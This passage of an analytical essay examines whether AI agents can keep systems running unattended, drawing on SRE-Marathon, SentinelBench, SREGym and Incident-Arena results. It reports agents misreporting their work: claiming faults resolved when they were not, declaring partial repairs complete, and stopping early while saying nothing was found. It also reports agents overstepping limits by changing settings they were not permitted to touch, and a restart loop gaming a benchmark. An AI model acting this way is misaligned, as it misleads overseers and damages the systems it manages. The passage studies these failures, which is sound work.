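The same study found that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. To measure the effect, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The fitted curve could then be steeper, so the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 50% horizon, which is the headline score, can therefore fall even when an agent becomes strictly more reliable.

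One of METR's alternative curves allows for such lapses by capping success at 99.5%, however easy the task. The size of the cap is a guess, based loosely on research into how often people slip on trivial tasks. If it held for repairs, an agent with one try at each would have at most a 59% chance of surviving 104 of them, no matter how long its horizon. That would be a serious problem for forecasting upkeep from horizons alone.

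### Failures that the agent can undo

The example's harshest assumption is that any failure is fatal. Real agents often try again. With *k* = 0.6, an agent that gets three independent tries at each repair fails all three 0.04% of the time. Its chance of lasting the year rises from 0.04% to about 96%.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) separates harmless failures from fatal ones by representing an agent's run as a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Success and fatal failure are absorbing states, which the agent never leaves. It can still reach either one from any other state. The paper tested the method on simulated runs, so it doesn't supply failure rates for real agents, but its way of classifying states is useful.

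In the simplest such chain, each try succeeds with probability *s*, does fatal damage with probability *f*, and otherwise leaves the agent free to try again. The chance that the repair eventually succeeds is *s*/(*s* + *f*), so harmless failures don't affect it. If one in ten of the failures under the *k* = 0.6 curve is fatal and the agent has unlimited independent tries at the rest, it has a 44% chance of lasting the year. For a 90% chance, no more than about one failure in 80 can be fatal.

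Many of the protections that make a failure harmless are ordinary engineering. An agent can back up its memory, keep the old version of its scaffold and try a fix on a copy first. This supports the view that self-maintenance is ordinary coding, because an agent that can build such protections no longer needs 99.3% of its first attempts to work. However, backups can't recover some losses, such as money already spent or an account that the provider has closed.

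Retrying also requires the agent to know that it has failed. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and checked the records afterwards for missing, wrong or extra changes. Many failed attempts had ended without an error, after valid actions that changed the records, so an agent that waited for an error message would not have retried them. The retry in the worked example therefore helps only if the agent checks whether its repair worked, and people who think upkeep is a separate skill expect agents to be bad at noticing such failures.

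Benchmarks also make a second try easier than it would be in practice. Li and colleagues' software restores the original records before every attempt. A running agent starts its second try with any changes the first one made, unless it can undo them.

### Tries that fail together

The 96% figure assumes that three tries are independent, and the evidence is strongly against this. METR's repeated runs of one model on one task all succeed or all fail much more often than they would if the runs were independent. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that on another benchmark, Toolathlon, only 22.5% of model-task pairs had both successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian had to add a correlation between runs to their statistical model, because an agent's general ability and a task's general difficulty do not fully determine how well that agent does on that task.

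The likely reason is that every try uses the same model. Randomness in its output may change how it investigates or writes a fix, and a second try will often correct a careless slip, but retrying will not supply a fact the model never learned or a permission the agent lacks.

*FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial auditing tasks, reports how much retries help when each model makes eight independent runs. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of the time on one try. It passed at least one of three tries 82% of the time, compared with the 97% expected if the tries had been unrelated and all tasks equally hard. Eight tries raised the figure only to 87%. After one failure, the second try failed about two times in three, and after two failures the third failed about six times in seven.

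The next table applies different degrees of correlation to the year of repairs. The third row uses 0.1, the value in one of METR's alternative curves. The last row assumes that a first failed repair leads to two more failures as often as a first failed audit did for Claude Opus 5.5.

| Tries at each repair | Constant hazard | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 16% | 0.04% |
| Three, independent | 99.9% | 96% |
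| Three, with a correlation of 0.1 | 96% | 74% |
| Three, failing together as on *FinancialAuditBench* | 35% | 1% |

The last row may be too pessimistic, because auditing is a different task from repair and some of the tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 failed eight times may have been unclear or wrongly scored. But the second row is probably too optimistic, especially under the Weibull curve. If *k* is below 1 because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, failures are concentrated in those tasks, and retrying them won't help much.

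Models with similar scores can differ greatly in how consistently they succeed. On *FinancialAuditBench*, Kimi K3 passed 29% of the time on one try and Gemini 3.8 Flash 28%, but Gemini passed all eight runs on 18% of tasks and Kimi on almost none. Kimi's successes were spread over more tasks, so its chance of at least one pass in three tries works out to about 47%, against 38% for Gemini. Kimi's pattern would be better for an agent that can recognize a good repair and undo a bad one, while Gemini's would be better for an agent that gets a single try at each repair, at least for the kinds of fault Gemini can fix.

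This evidence supports the intermediate view and counts against forecasting upkeep from horizons alone, but it does not show that the missing ability is distinct from coding ability. A stronger model, or a different model of equal strength, might fix the same fault on the first try. An agent that can use several models would therefore have better odds than one that keeps retrying with the same model.

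### Faults that share a cause

Different repairs can also fail for the same reason. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) followed an agent through 500 tasks as it added lessons after its failures. The agent failed 142 tasks, and 81% of those failures resembled at least one later failure in their description and diagnosis. Half resembled five or more later failures. The comparison used an automatic measure of text similarity, so some of the matches may be superficial, but the agent kept failing because of the same weakness after adding lessons about it.

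Correlation between the outcomes of different repairs improves a single agent's odds of lasting a year without any failure. If each of 104 repairs had an independent 7.3% chance of failure, the rate under the *k* = 0.6 curve, almost no agent would survive. If all 104 depended on one underlying ability, so that an agent either passed them all or failed them all, 92.7% of agents would survive. Real faults must lie somewhere between these extremes, and nobody seems to have measured where.

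Making copies of itself protects an agent less if the copies can fail from the same cause. With a constant hazard and one try at each repair, a single copy has a 16% chance of lasting the year. If ten copies fail independently, there is an 84% chance that at least one lasts. But copies of one agent run the same model on the same scaffold, so a software update that breaks the scaffold in a way the model can't repair stops all ten.

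## Keeping watch over a system that never stops

In the worked example of a year's repairs, somebody had already found and described each fault, but an agent running alone has to find them itself. If two faults occur each week, nearly every hour of its watch will be free of faults.

### Wake-ups, alert rules and notes

A language model does nothing between calls, so another program has to decide when to call it. In the simplest setup, the scaffold uses a timer to call the agent at a fixed interval. The agent looks over the system, then stops until the next call.

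An agent that checks at short intervals can react quickly, but it makes a great many checks. One that wakes every two minutes makes 262,800 a year. If one check in a thousand raised a false alarm, there would be about 263 false alarms a year, compared with the 104 real faults in the earlier example. Each false alarm costs money and may lead the agent to "repair" something that was working.

The alternative is an alert rule, a condition that ordinary software checks continuously, such as more than a tenth of requests failing for a full minute. The software calls the agent only when the condition is met.

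*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 100 tasks that are mostly waiting, such as watching a share price until it reaches a certain level. In one version, GPT-5.4 could only sleep for a time it chose and then look again. In the other, it described the event it was waiting for, and a loop of ordinary code checked the web page for changes every second and called the model only when it found one.

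| GPT-5.4's method | Success, waits up to 10 minutes | Success, waits up to 40 minutes | Median cost of a 40-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep and look again | 68% | 56% | $4.65 |
| Coded wait | 75% | 69% | $0.48 |

In the longer tasks, most failures with the sleep tool came from stopping too early. GPT-5.4 would sometimes stop and report that it had checked and found nothing, although it was supposed to keep watching until something happened. In 20 of the 100 tasks the event never came, and the right response was to wait until the end. Even in the ten-minute version, GPT-5.4 did so 70% of the time with the sleep tool, compared with 95% with the coded wait.

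The coded wait succeeded on 50% of the tasks that required the agent to act, often by opening messages to read them, compared with 60% for sleeping. The difference is about four tasks, so it may be chance, but it is unsurprising because code that watches a page reacts only to what the page shows.

An agent can also write the alert rules itself. *HiMe* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on data from wearable health devices. A model turned the user's request into a statistical condition that took little compute to check, and the full analysis ran only when the data met it. The rules used 49 to 121 times fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models process) than running the same analysis on a fixed schedule. They caught more of the planted anomalies than the fixed schedule did with two of the four models tested, and fewer with the other two. All four models were small, and the detection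 figures cover only cases in which a rule fired, so they may omit rules that never fired.

Whatever wakes the agent, it needs a record of what it did last time, because a half-repaired fault can look like a new one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agents, defines an always-on agent by this stored state. An agent that wakes only once a day therefore qualifies if its earlier notes affect what it does, and running constantly is not enough if the agent forgets everything between requests.

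### Does a model get tired of watching?

People are bad at this kind of work. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a test that the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised in the 1940s to find the best shift length for airborne radar operators. Volunteers watched a pointer that moved the same distance every second and reported when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes. After the first half hour they missed many more skips, and their performance stayed low for as long as they continued. Volunteers who took a half-hour break recovered completely.

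Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and they still disagree about its cause. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the main explanations. People may become less sensitive, so a skip is harder to tell from an ordinary step. They may grow more reluctant to report anything doubtful. Or they may look away or daydream some of the time, which is hard to distinguish from the other two explanations in the data. Interruptions and feedback on performance reduce the decrement, while urging people to concentrate has no effect.

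A model that starts afresh at every wake-up is like a volunteer who has just come back from a break, because its weights do not change between calls. Given the same input, it is as likely to notice a fault at the hundred-thousandth check as at the first. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) borrows a hypothesis about rare events from the human research, but describes the vigilance decrement itself as attentional and physiological, with "no obvious analogue in a stateless next-token predictor".

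But if the scaffold keeps one conversation going, the model's input keeps growing. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) reports that language models get worse during long generations and with long inputs, though it tested models of only 1 to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind leading agents. Stored notes might also make an agent reluctant to raise an alarm, as some psychologists have found in people. An agent that reads that its last 5,000 checks found nothing may require stronger evidence before it reports a fault. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by showing the same fault to copies of an agent with different histories.

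GPT-5.4's success on *SentinelBench* fell as the waits got longer, mostly because it stopped watching early. The decline looks a little like a vigilance decrement, but Mackworth's volunteers missed signals while still keeping watch. A scaffold can correct early stopping by waking the agent again whether or not it treats the job as finished.

### Writing the watch once

On the view that self-maintenance is ordinary coding, an agent needs no special skill to watch a system, because it can write a monitor once and that program will keep testing a condition every second for as long as it runs.

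Human practice offers some support. Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping live software services running, and Google's *Introduction* to the subject defines it as "what happens when you ask a software engineer to design an operations team". Google limits manual operations to half of these engineers' time so that they spend the rest writing software, much of it to eliminate the manual work. For monitoring, Google's rule is that software should interpret the signals and notify people only when they need to act.

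Between 50% and 60% of the engineers in these teams came through Google's standard hiring process for software engineers. The others nearly met that standard and had skills that most software engineers lack, usually in networking or the internals of the Unix operating system. Google has found no practical difference in performance between the two groups. This is about the closest human evidence comes to testing whether upkeep is a separate skill, and it favors the view that upkeep is ordinary coding. The test is not clean, because Google gives no figures for the comparison and prepares everyone for emergencies with exercises and written playbooks. Google estimates that engineers make repairs about three times as fast with a playbook as they do when improvising.

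Google's account also gives reasons to doubt that anyone can write monitoring rules once and leave them unchanged. About 70% of outages come from changes to a live system, and a changed system can fail in ways that the old rules do not cover. Google's engineers write a review after every significant incident, and they especially value incidents that set off no alert, because those probably reveal a gap in the monitoring. A company can learn of such incidents from customer complaints, but an agent running alone may have no sign of them except a falling bank balance.

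How well agents write their own monitoring therefore matters for the coding view. In experiments by Cao and colleagues that changed only one thing at a time, Codex's checks did badly under the original instructions. On a busy live system, many things go wrong together, and their symptoms mix.

### A test that keeps running

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) tests agents continuously, putting them in charge of a system that keeps running while faults arrive unannounced and overlap. Most earlier tests of this work were episodic. They started from a clean system, presented one problem and ended when the agent submitted an answer.

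The agent operates one of three live applications under simulated customer traffic. Two are online shops, built from 11 and 20 small programs called services, and the third is a train-ticket system with 41. Faults come from a catalog of 700, in proportions based on a study of serious incidents at a large cloud provider. Many of the faults are plausible code changes that pass the usual tests, such as a new price check that rejects valid prices below one dollar.

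Each run injects about 60 faults in an hour, at a rate that rises fourfold, and then continues for half an hour without new ones. On average, about six faults are active at a time, with 10 or 11 at the peak. Each fault lasts 4 to 12 minutes before the benchmark removes it.

Every 120 seconds, the benchmark starts the agent in a fresh process and gives it up to 110 seconds to work. The agent sees every alert that a fixed set of 44 rules has raised so far, along with whatever it saved in its private workspace. It has 19 tools for reading logs and measurements, reporting incidents, and changing the system by restarting a service, returning it to an earlier version, or patching its code.

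A fault can pass through three stages.

1. Correlation: the agent reports an incident that includes at least one alert caused by the fault.
2. Localization: the agent correctly names both the responsible service and the faulty artifact, such as a particular setting or piece of code.
3. Repair: the agent takes an action, and evidence from the system confirms recovery before the benchmark removes the fault.

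For each fault, *a*, *b* and *c* are 1 if the agent passes the corresponding stage and 0 if it doesn't. The score for a run is

100 × (1 − *d*/2) × the average over all faults of (*a* + *ab* + *abc*)/3

where *d* is 1 if the agent attempts a forbidden operation, such as reading a protected secret, and 0 otherwise. The products enforce the order of the stages, so a repair earns nothing here unless the agent has also correlated and located the fault. Suppose that a run has four faults, and the agent takes one through all three stages, correlates a second and misses the others. It scores 100 × (1 + 1/3)/4, or 33.3. An agent that correlated and located every fault but never repaired anything would score 66.7.

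Tian and colleagues tested ten methods. One uses no language model, and they ran the other nine with both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives the better of the two results for seven of those nine.

| Method | How it works | Correlated | Located | Repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Rules group most alerts, then one model call plans repairs | 78% | 49% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
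| Runbook | Fixed rules only, with no model | 66% | 36% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| ORBIT | Code merges alerts; the model works from a stored agenda | 77% | 1% | 0% | 25.9 |
| ReAct | The model chooses every tool call, starting afresh each time | 69% | 8% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| RAG | One model call groups alerts and plans repairs | 43% | 40% | 0% | 23.5 |
| Codex | OpenAI's coding agent, in one continuing conversation | 50% | 14% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
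| Claude Code | Anthropic's coding agent, with notes it writes itself | 41% | 7% | 0% | 14.3 |

The best score was 41.3 out of 100, and nearly all of it came from the first two stages. No method repaired more than 2.4% of faults while they were active. Only Keep-agent completed all three stages for any fault, one with Kimi K2.5 and two with GPT-5.6 Luna.

The Runbook is a table that matches each kind of alert to one scripted action. It returns a service to its previous version when errors rise, restarts the service when part of it fails, and adds copies when none is available. It uses no language model, but it came second overall and repaired the largest share of faults.

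Comparing Keep-agent with RAG gives the clearest evidence about using ordinary code to watch a system. Both use the same prompt, evidence collection method and repair plan format, but they differ in how much of the alert grouping the model does. Ordinary code did the grouping better than either model. Using fixed rules for most of it raised the score from 23.5 to 41.3 with Kimi K2.5, and from 8.2 to 31.3 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

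That only partly supports the coding position, because *SRE-Marathon* supplies the alert rules. An agent on its own would have to write them, and the benchmark gives agents no tool for doing so. This protects the scoring, but it also removes the option that the coding view relies on most. In a pilot, one fault stayed below every rule's threshold and raised no alert, so an agent that could not extend the monitoring had little chance of noticing it.

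Constant checking can also be expensive. With Kimi K2.5, a run of 45 wake-ups cost $0.72 for Keep-agent and $4.02 for ReAct. At those prices, waking every two minutes for a year would cost about $4,200 with Keep-agent and $23,500 with ReAct. Each wake-up would probably cost less on a quieter system, and an agent that slept until an alert fired would avoid most of the remaining cost.

### More reports, few repairs

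The share of faults that agents correlated stayed fairly stable through the 90-minute runs, whereas the performance of Mackworth's volunteers would have declined well before the end. The results for the two coding agents also show no clear benefit from starting afresh. Codex, which continued one conversation throughout, correlated more faults than Claude Code when both used GPT-5.6 Luna and fewer when both used Kimi K2.5. But the alert rules had already picked out the signals, so these results are little evidence of how well agents would notice trouble without them.

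The agents spent their calls differently as the load grew. ReAct's calls to the reporting tool rose from 3.9 to 35.5 per wake-up, while its calls for information rose only from 8.9 to 13.8. Calls that would change the system stayed rare for every method, averaging at most 5.3 per wake-up in any ten-minute period. Some of the extra reporting is only bookkeeping. ORBIT's report calls rose from 13 to 152 per wake-up, but its code republishes the complete list of alerts and incidents each time, before the model does anything.

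When agents did act, they usually chose the right service but the wrong remedy. ReAct took 46 actions in its three runs with Kimi K2.5, and 44 of them targeted a service with a live fault, but it never repaired those faults. Keep-agent acted more often, but 46% of its actions targeted services with no live fault. For about a third of all faults, it located the fault but did not act on it.

Two runs with the same type of fault show what a successful repair required. In both, a deployment specified a bad version of a packaged program, and the fix was to roll the service back to its previous version. Keep-agent encountered the fault in one shop's checkout service at minute 62, while four other faults were active. It identified the cause and rolled the service back at minute 65. The service had recovered by minute 70, two minutes before the benchmark would have removed the fault.

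In the other shop, Claude Code also identified the right service. It made two configuration changes that had no effect, then tried a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. At minute 52 it applied the correct remedy by rolling the service back, but the benchmark removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback could take effect, so Claude Code got no credit.

It is unclear whether any of this activity helped the simulated customers. Tian and colleagues divided the harm to customer traffic in each run by the harm in a matching run where nobody intervened. The Runbook scored 111%, slightly worse than doing nothing. ORBIT never changed the system, yet it scored 93% with one model and 99% with the other. Each run was compared with only one no-action run, so differences of several points may be noise.

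### How much the low scores prove

The fault rate was deliberately extreme. Google wants its on-call engineers to handle at most two events in a shift of 8 to 12 hours, and sixty faults in an hour is 240 to 360 times that rate. An agent that met two faults a week would take 30 weeks to meet sixty.

The short duration of each fault also lowered the repair rate. A four-minute fault spans only two wake-ups, and most alert rules wait a minute before they fire. In the Keep-agent case, the service took up to five minutes to recover after the correct repair, which is longer than some faults last. A crashed process or an expired key, by contrast, stays broken until somebody fixes it, so an agent maintaining itself would often have hours to try a second remedy.

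Tian and colleagues chose both models for their price, with a budget under $8 a run, and neither was the most capable available. They ran each combination of method and model only once per application. When they reran ReAct with Kimi K2.5 on one shop using different sequences of faults, its score ranged from 7.3 to 20.1. In the main comparison, all the methods faced the same sequences, which makes the ranking fairer, but a lead of a few points could disappear with different sequences.

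The scoring is strict too. A diagnosis that names the right cause in words the benchmark does not recognize earns nothing for localization.

Lighter runs gave much better results. Tian and colleagues gave ReAct five or ten faults, one per wake-up, and left every fault in place until the end of the run.

| Kimi K2.5 with ReAct | Correlated | Located | Repaired | All three stages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
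| 5 faults | 80% | 20% | 50% | 16.7% | 38.9 |
| 10 faults | 73% | 28% | 18% | 6.7% | 34.8 |
| About 60 faults | 69% | 8% | 0.6% | 0% | 25.4 |

The repair rate was under 1% in the marathon and 50% in the short runs, with the same model and method. The marathon figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often even this cheap agent would repair faults that arrived slowly and stayed. Load may not fully explain the difference, because the short runs also used different machines, fault sequences and wake-up intervals, and their faults lasted longer. Tian and colleagues treat the comparison as qualitative.

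Still, 50% is far below the 99.3% needed for even odds of lasting the year if any failed repair is fatal. ReAct also repaired more of the five faults than it located, so some of its repairs worked without a diagnosis that the benchmark accepted. A restart or rollback can fix a fault that the agent has not understood, but the same fault may return.

A test at a realistic rate might be harder in another way, because an agent running alone for a year would mostly have nothing to do, whereas *SRE-Marathon* overloads its agents. The *SentinelBench* tasks in which nothing ever happens are closer to that situation, and GPT-5.4 abandoned some of them within ten minutes.

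### Stronger models on single incidents

Nobody seems to have published a run of *SRE-Marathon* with frontier models. The nearest evidence comes from *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), an episodic benchmark released a month later. *Incident-Arena* tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Zhipu on 20 incidents in live applications, with up to an hour for each. The best configuration repaired 64.3%.

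In Fu and colleagues' benchmark, customer traffic continues for three minutes after the agent stops, and response times and error rates must stay within healthy limits. The benchmark also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds. An agent fails if it damages protected data or changes something outside its permitted scope, even if the service has recovered.

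| | *Incident-Arena* (episodic) | *SRE-Marathon* (continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent learns of trouble | It receives an incident to resolve | It reads a stream of alerts |
| Workload | One incident per run | About sixty overlapping faults |
| Time | Up to 60 minutes for the incident | 110 seconds per wake-up, while each fault lasts 4 to 12 minutes |
| Models | Frontier models | Two cheaper models |
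| Best repair rate | 64.3% | 2.4% |

The two tests differ in almost every respect, so the gap between their repair rates does not measure how hard continuous work is. The gap does suggest that haste and cheap models account for much of the failure on *SRE-Marathon*. On SREGym, another episodic benchmark, frontier agents fixed up to 78.5% of faults.

Haste and cheap models can't explain all of the failures, though. The best configuration on *Incident-Arena* still failed more than a third of the time, even though somebody had already pointed out the incidents. Fu and colleagues designed the tasks to expose weaknesses in frontier models, so everyday faults would probably be easier. But applying the wrong remedy after finding the right cause isn't unique to *SRE-Marathon*. Fu and colleagues cite the R2Act benchmark, in which 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid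 recovery action.

To measure what continuity adds, researchers would have to give one strong model the same faults twice, first announced one at a time and then unannounced in a system that keeps running. The second run would need a realistic fault rate, and the model would have to be allowed to write its own alert rules. If the model did nearly as well in the second run, that would be the best evidence yet for the coding view on noticing faults. If it repaired the announced faults but missed them in the running system, that would be direct evidence that watching a system requires something coding tasks don't include.

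## Diagnosing failures nobody anticipated

An agent that receives an alert knows something is wrong, but often not why. It can write a script to recognize and fix a fault it foresees, so the faults that still need diagnosis are mostly ones it did not foresee. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same effect in industrial plants, where automatic controls ran the process and people took over when something went wrong. She wrote that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves that person "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate".

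Bainbridge's concern that human operators lose skills they rarely use does not apply to AI models, but others do. Operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build a picture of what the plant was doing. An agent started by an alert has no such picture unless its notes provide one. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is out of control. If a program slowly uses up memory, a script that restarts it every night would hide the problem in the same way.

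Bainbridge pointed out that written procedures cannot cover every possibility and that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Training therefore has to teach general strategies, for instance through practice on rare faults that only the trainer knows about. Diagnosis benchmarks likewise cannot test failures that nobody anticipated, because researchers choose and inject every fault, including those the agent does not expect.

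### How diagnosis differs from coding to a specification

A programmer with a specification knows what the program should do and can usually run the tests many times from the same starting state. Someone diagnosing a live system has less information, because logs and measurements cover only what somebody chose to record. For example, a cap on a program's memory or processor time can contribute to a failure without producing an error message, so an agent may find it only by reading the configuration.

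Several causes can fit the same evidence. A program that keeps crashing and has a low memory limit may be running out of memory, or it may have the wrong password for its database. Investigating can also change the system. A restart may clear the symptom and erase the evidence. A test request adds load to a system that may already be overloaded, and a mistaken fix adds another change that the next hypothesis has to account for.

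Debugging an ordinary program involves some of this, so the difference is one of degree. But a fault in a live system can spread or disappear during diagnosis, whereas most program bugs stay as they are.

### Scoring diagnosis and repair separately

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 90 problems on live systems. In each one, an application such as an online shop or a hotel-booking site runs on Kubernetes, widely used software for running many programs across a group of machines. The researchers break something, and the agent has half an hour to investigate and repair it.

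The agent first submits a written diagnosis. A language model compares it with the true cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions, three each on where the fault began, what the fault was and how far its effects reached. A diagnosis needs seven out of nine to pass, so getting any one topic entirely wrong means failing. The model's verdict matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. The agent then repairs the system without learning whether its diagnosis was right, and the benchmark checks that the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

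Something minor is nearly always failing on a large live system, so Clark and colleagues ran every problem both with and without noise. Noise here means brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself. Each agent attempted each problem three times in each condition. In the table, the first figure in each pair is without noise and the second is with it.

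| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6%, 62.6% | 75.6%, 76.3% | 60.7%, 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0%, 59.3% | 63.7%, 61.9% | 53.3%, 45.9% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5%, 51.5% | 78.5%, 61.1% | 54.8%, 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4%, 38.1% | 40.4%, 41.9% | 27.4%, 26.7% |

Stratus is an agent built for site reliability engineering (SRE), while Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents. Noise lowered the diagnosis score in every row but had little effect on repair, except for Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which often ran out of time.

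### Unfamiliar kinds of failure

Most of the 90 problems resemble those in older benchmarks. Clark and colleagues took 34 directly from two of them, and another 43 involve similar failures in different applications or components. The remaining 13 involve kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lacked, including faulty hardware and failures with several interacting causes. The next table gives the share of runs without noise in which the agent both diagnosed and repaired the failure.

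| Agent and model | 34 older problems | 43 similar problems | 13 problems of new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% |

The drop may have occurred because the models had seen the older problems in training. The middle column is evidence against this, because the agents did about as well on new problems of familiar kinds as on the older ones.

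However, these scores are rough estimates because they come from only thirteen problems. Claude Code succeeded in 11 of 39 runs (28.2%) without noise and 19 of 39 (48.7%) with it, although noise should make the problems harder. Still, every agent did worse on the new kinds of failure than on either of the other groups, both with and without noise.

Claude Code's drop came entirely from diagnosis. Without noise, it repaired 74.4% of the new kinds of failure, slightly more than the 71.6% of older problems, but its rate of correct diagnosis fell from 74.5% to 38.5%. Codex got worse at both diagnosis and repair, and its repair rate fell from 66.7% to 41.0%.

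One of the new problems simulates a failing disk. File reads on one machine sometimes return errors, and the databases on that machine crash with the message "read: input/output error". In nine runs without noise, three each by Stratus, Claude Code and Codex, no diagnosis met more than two of the nine criteria, and none identified the kind of fault. The agents blamed dropped connections, too much user traffic, or application code that handled the error badly. None proposed checking the disk, for example by reading the operating system's log or the disk's health report, which Clark and colleagues describe as standard steps for an engineer.

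Other new problems involve metastable failures, which are overloads that sustain themselves after their trigger has ended. In one problem, a hotel-booking application receives 3,000 requests a second. Its programs abandon a call after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times. A short burst of other work slows the processors, so calls time out and the programs retry them all at once. After the burst ends, the retries keep the system overloaded.

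Each metastable problem combines a bad setting of this sort with a constraint on the system's resources. Agents reliably found the bad setting, which shows up in records of individual requests, but they almost never found the constraint, which produces no error. In one run, Codex found the constraint but then dismissed the bad setting as a side effect. No agent identified both causes in any run. In some runs, agents restored the system anyway by correcting the setting and restarting the affected programs, but they probably left the constraint in place.

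An agent can also precisely diagnose a fault that does not exist. In another metastable problem, a bad setting made programs pause too often to free unused memory. The agent noticed a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services, although the receiving service finished its own work in microseconds. It concluded that a network rule was adding 150 milliseconds in each direction. The numbers fit, but there was no such rule, and the agent never restarted the programs that were causing the delay.

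### Settling on the first anomaly

All the agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly they found as the cause. In one problem, the front end of an online shop lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Stratus attributed the failure to a low memory limit in another part of the shop and raised the limit, which did not help. Claude Code attributed it to the software that records requests.

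Agents sometimes kept their first explanation even after finding evidence of the real cause. In another problem, a program kept crashing because somebody had changed the password of the database it depended on. Agents often blamed the program's low memory limit, even though they had seen a basic network check of the database succeed while the program's own connection failed, which points to a login problem. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause and still blamed memory.

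Clark and colleagues write that a human engineer would have pursued several hypotheses at once. They report no human results on these problems, so the comparison is based on their experience of the profession.

### Repairs that worked despite a wrong diagnosis

A wrong diagnosis often did not prevent a successful repair. The table gives the repair rates without noise.

| Agent and model | Repaired after a correct diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis |
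|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 54% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76% | 35% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 62% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 68% | 22% |

Over all 90 problems, about a fifth of Claude Code's successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. On the new kinds of failure, 18 of its 29 successful repairs did. When it did not understand the cause of a failure, it seems to have relied on remedies that work for many causes. The light runs of *SRE-Marathon* also produced more repairs than correct diagnoses.

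These agents submitted a diagnosis before starting the repair and could form a new hypothesis if the failure persisted, so some of them may have understood the fault by the end. Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. In other cases, the agent recognized a symptom and applied the usual remedy without finding the cause.

Leaving the cause of a failure unfixed matters more when an agent has to keep running for a year than when it handles a single incident, and tests that check only alerts can miss unfixed causes. Clark and colleagues report that on ITBench, one of the older benchmarks, a loop that only restarts programs could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems by clearing the alert without fixing the defect.

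Mistaken repairs also leave changes behind, such as a raised memory limit when memory was not the problem. Fu and colleagues found that in many failed runs on *Incident-Arena*, agents changed a setting that the task did not permit them to change. In 261 of the 439 such runs where the setting was recorded, it belonged to a different subsystem from the one at fault. If an agent makes changes like these to its own environment for months, later failures will be harder to diagnose.

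An agent can also mistakenly report that it has repaired a fault. Fu and colleagues built a version of one task in which a hidden process put the fault back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault, each time after running a test that happened to succeed just before the fault returned. On the normal version of the task, the same agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs. The experiment used only one agent and a deliberately extreme fault. But many real faults are intermittent, and a single successful test is weak evidence that an intermittent fault is gone.

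### How the newest models fail

The models in *SREGym* are several generations old. *Incident-Arena* covers much newer ones, though it scores only the repair. Averaged over all reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, compared with 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 36% for Claude Opus 5.

These models usually started on the right repair quickly, with a median of 3.3 minutes to the first correct action out of the hour allowed. Finding all the faults was harder. Twelve of the 20 tasks contain more than one fault, and Fu and colleagues compared each run on those tasks with a reference solution.

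| Changes the agent made | Runs | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Every change in the reference solution | 964 | 53% |
| Only some of them | 595 | 2.5% |
| None of them | 220 | 0% |

In 549 of the 595 partial repairs, the agent declared the job complete. This looks like the behavior in *SREGym*, where agents stop at the first plausible cause. The figures pool ten models, so they do not show how often the best models still make this mistake.

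Across all 20 tasks, agents made every change in the reference solution in 55% of runs, but only 59% of those runs passed. Of the 672 that failed, about half failed only because the service was still unhealthy. In most of these, the agent had left damage from the fault, such as duplicate records, that kept the service from recovering. In some, it had stopped while a backlog was still clearing. Nearly all the other failed runs failed a safety check, often because the agent spoiled a correct repair with a further change. In 38 runs, for example, it fixed a limit on database connections and then raised it too far.

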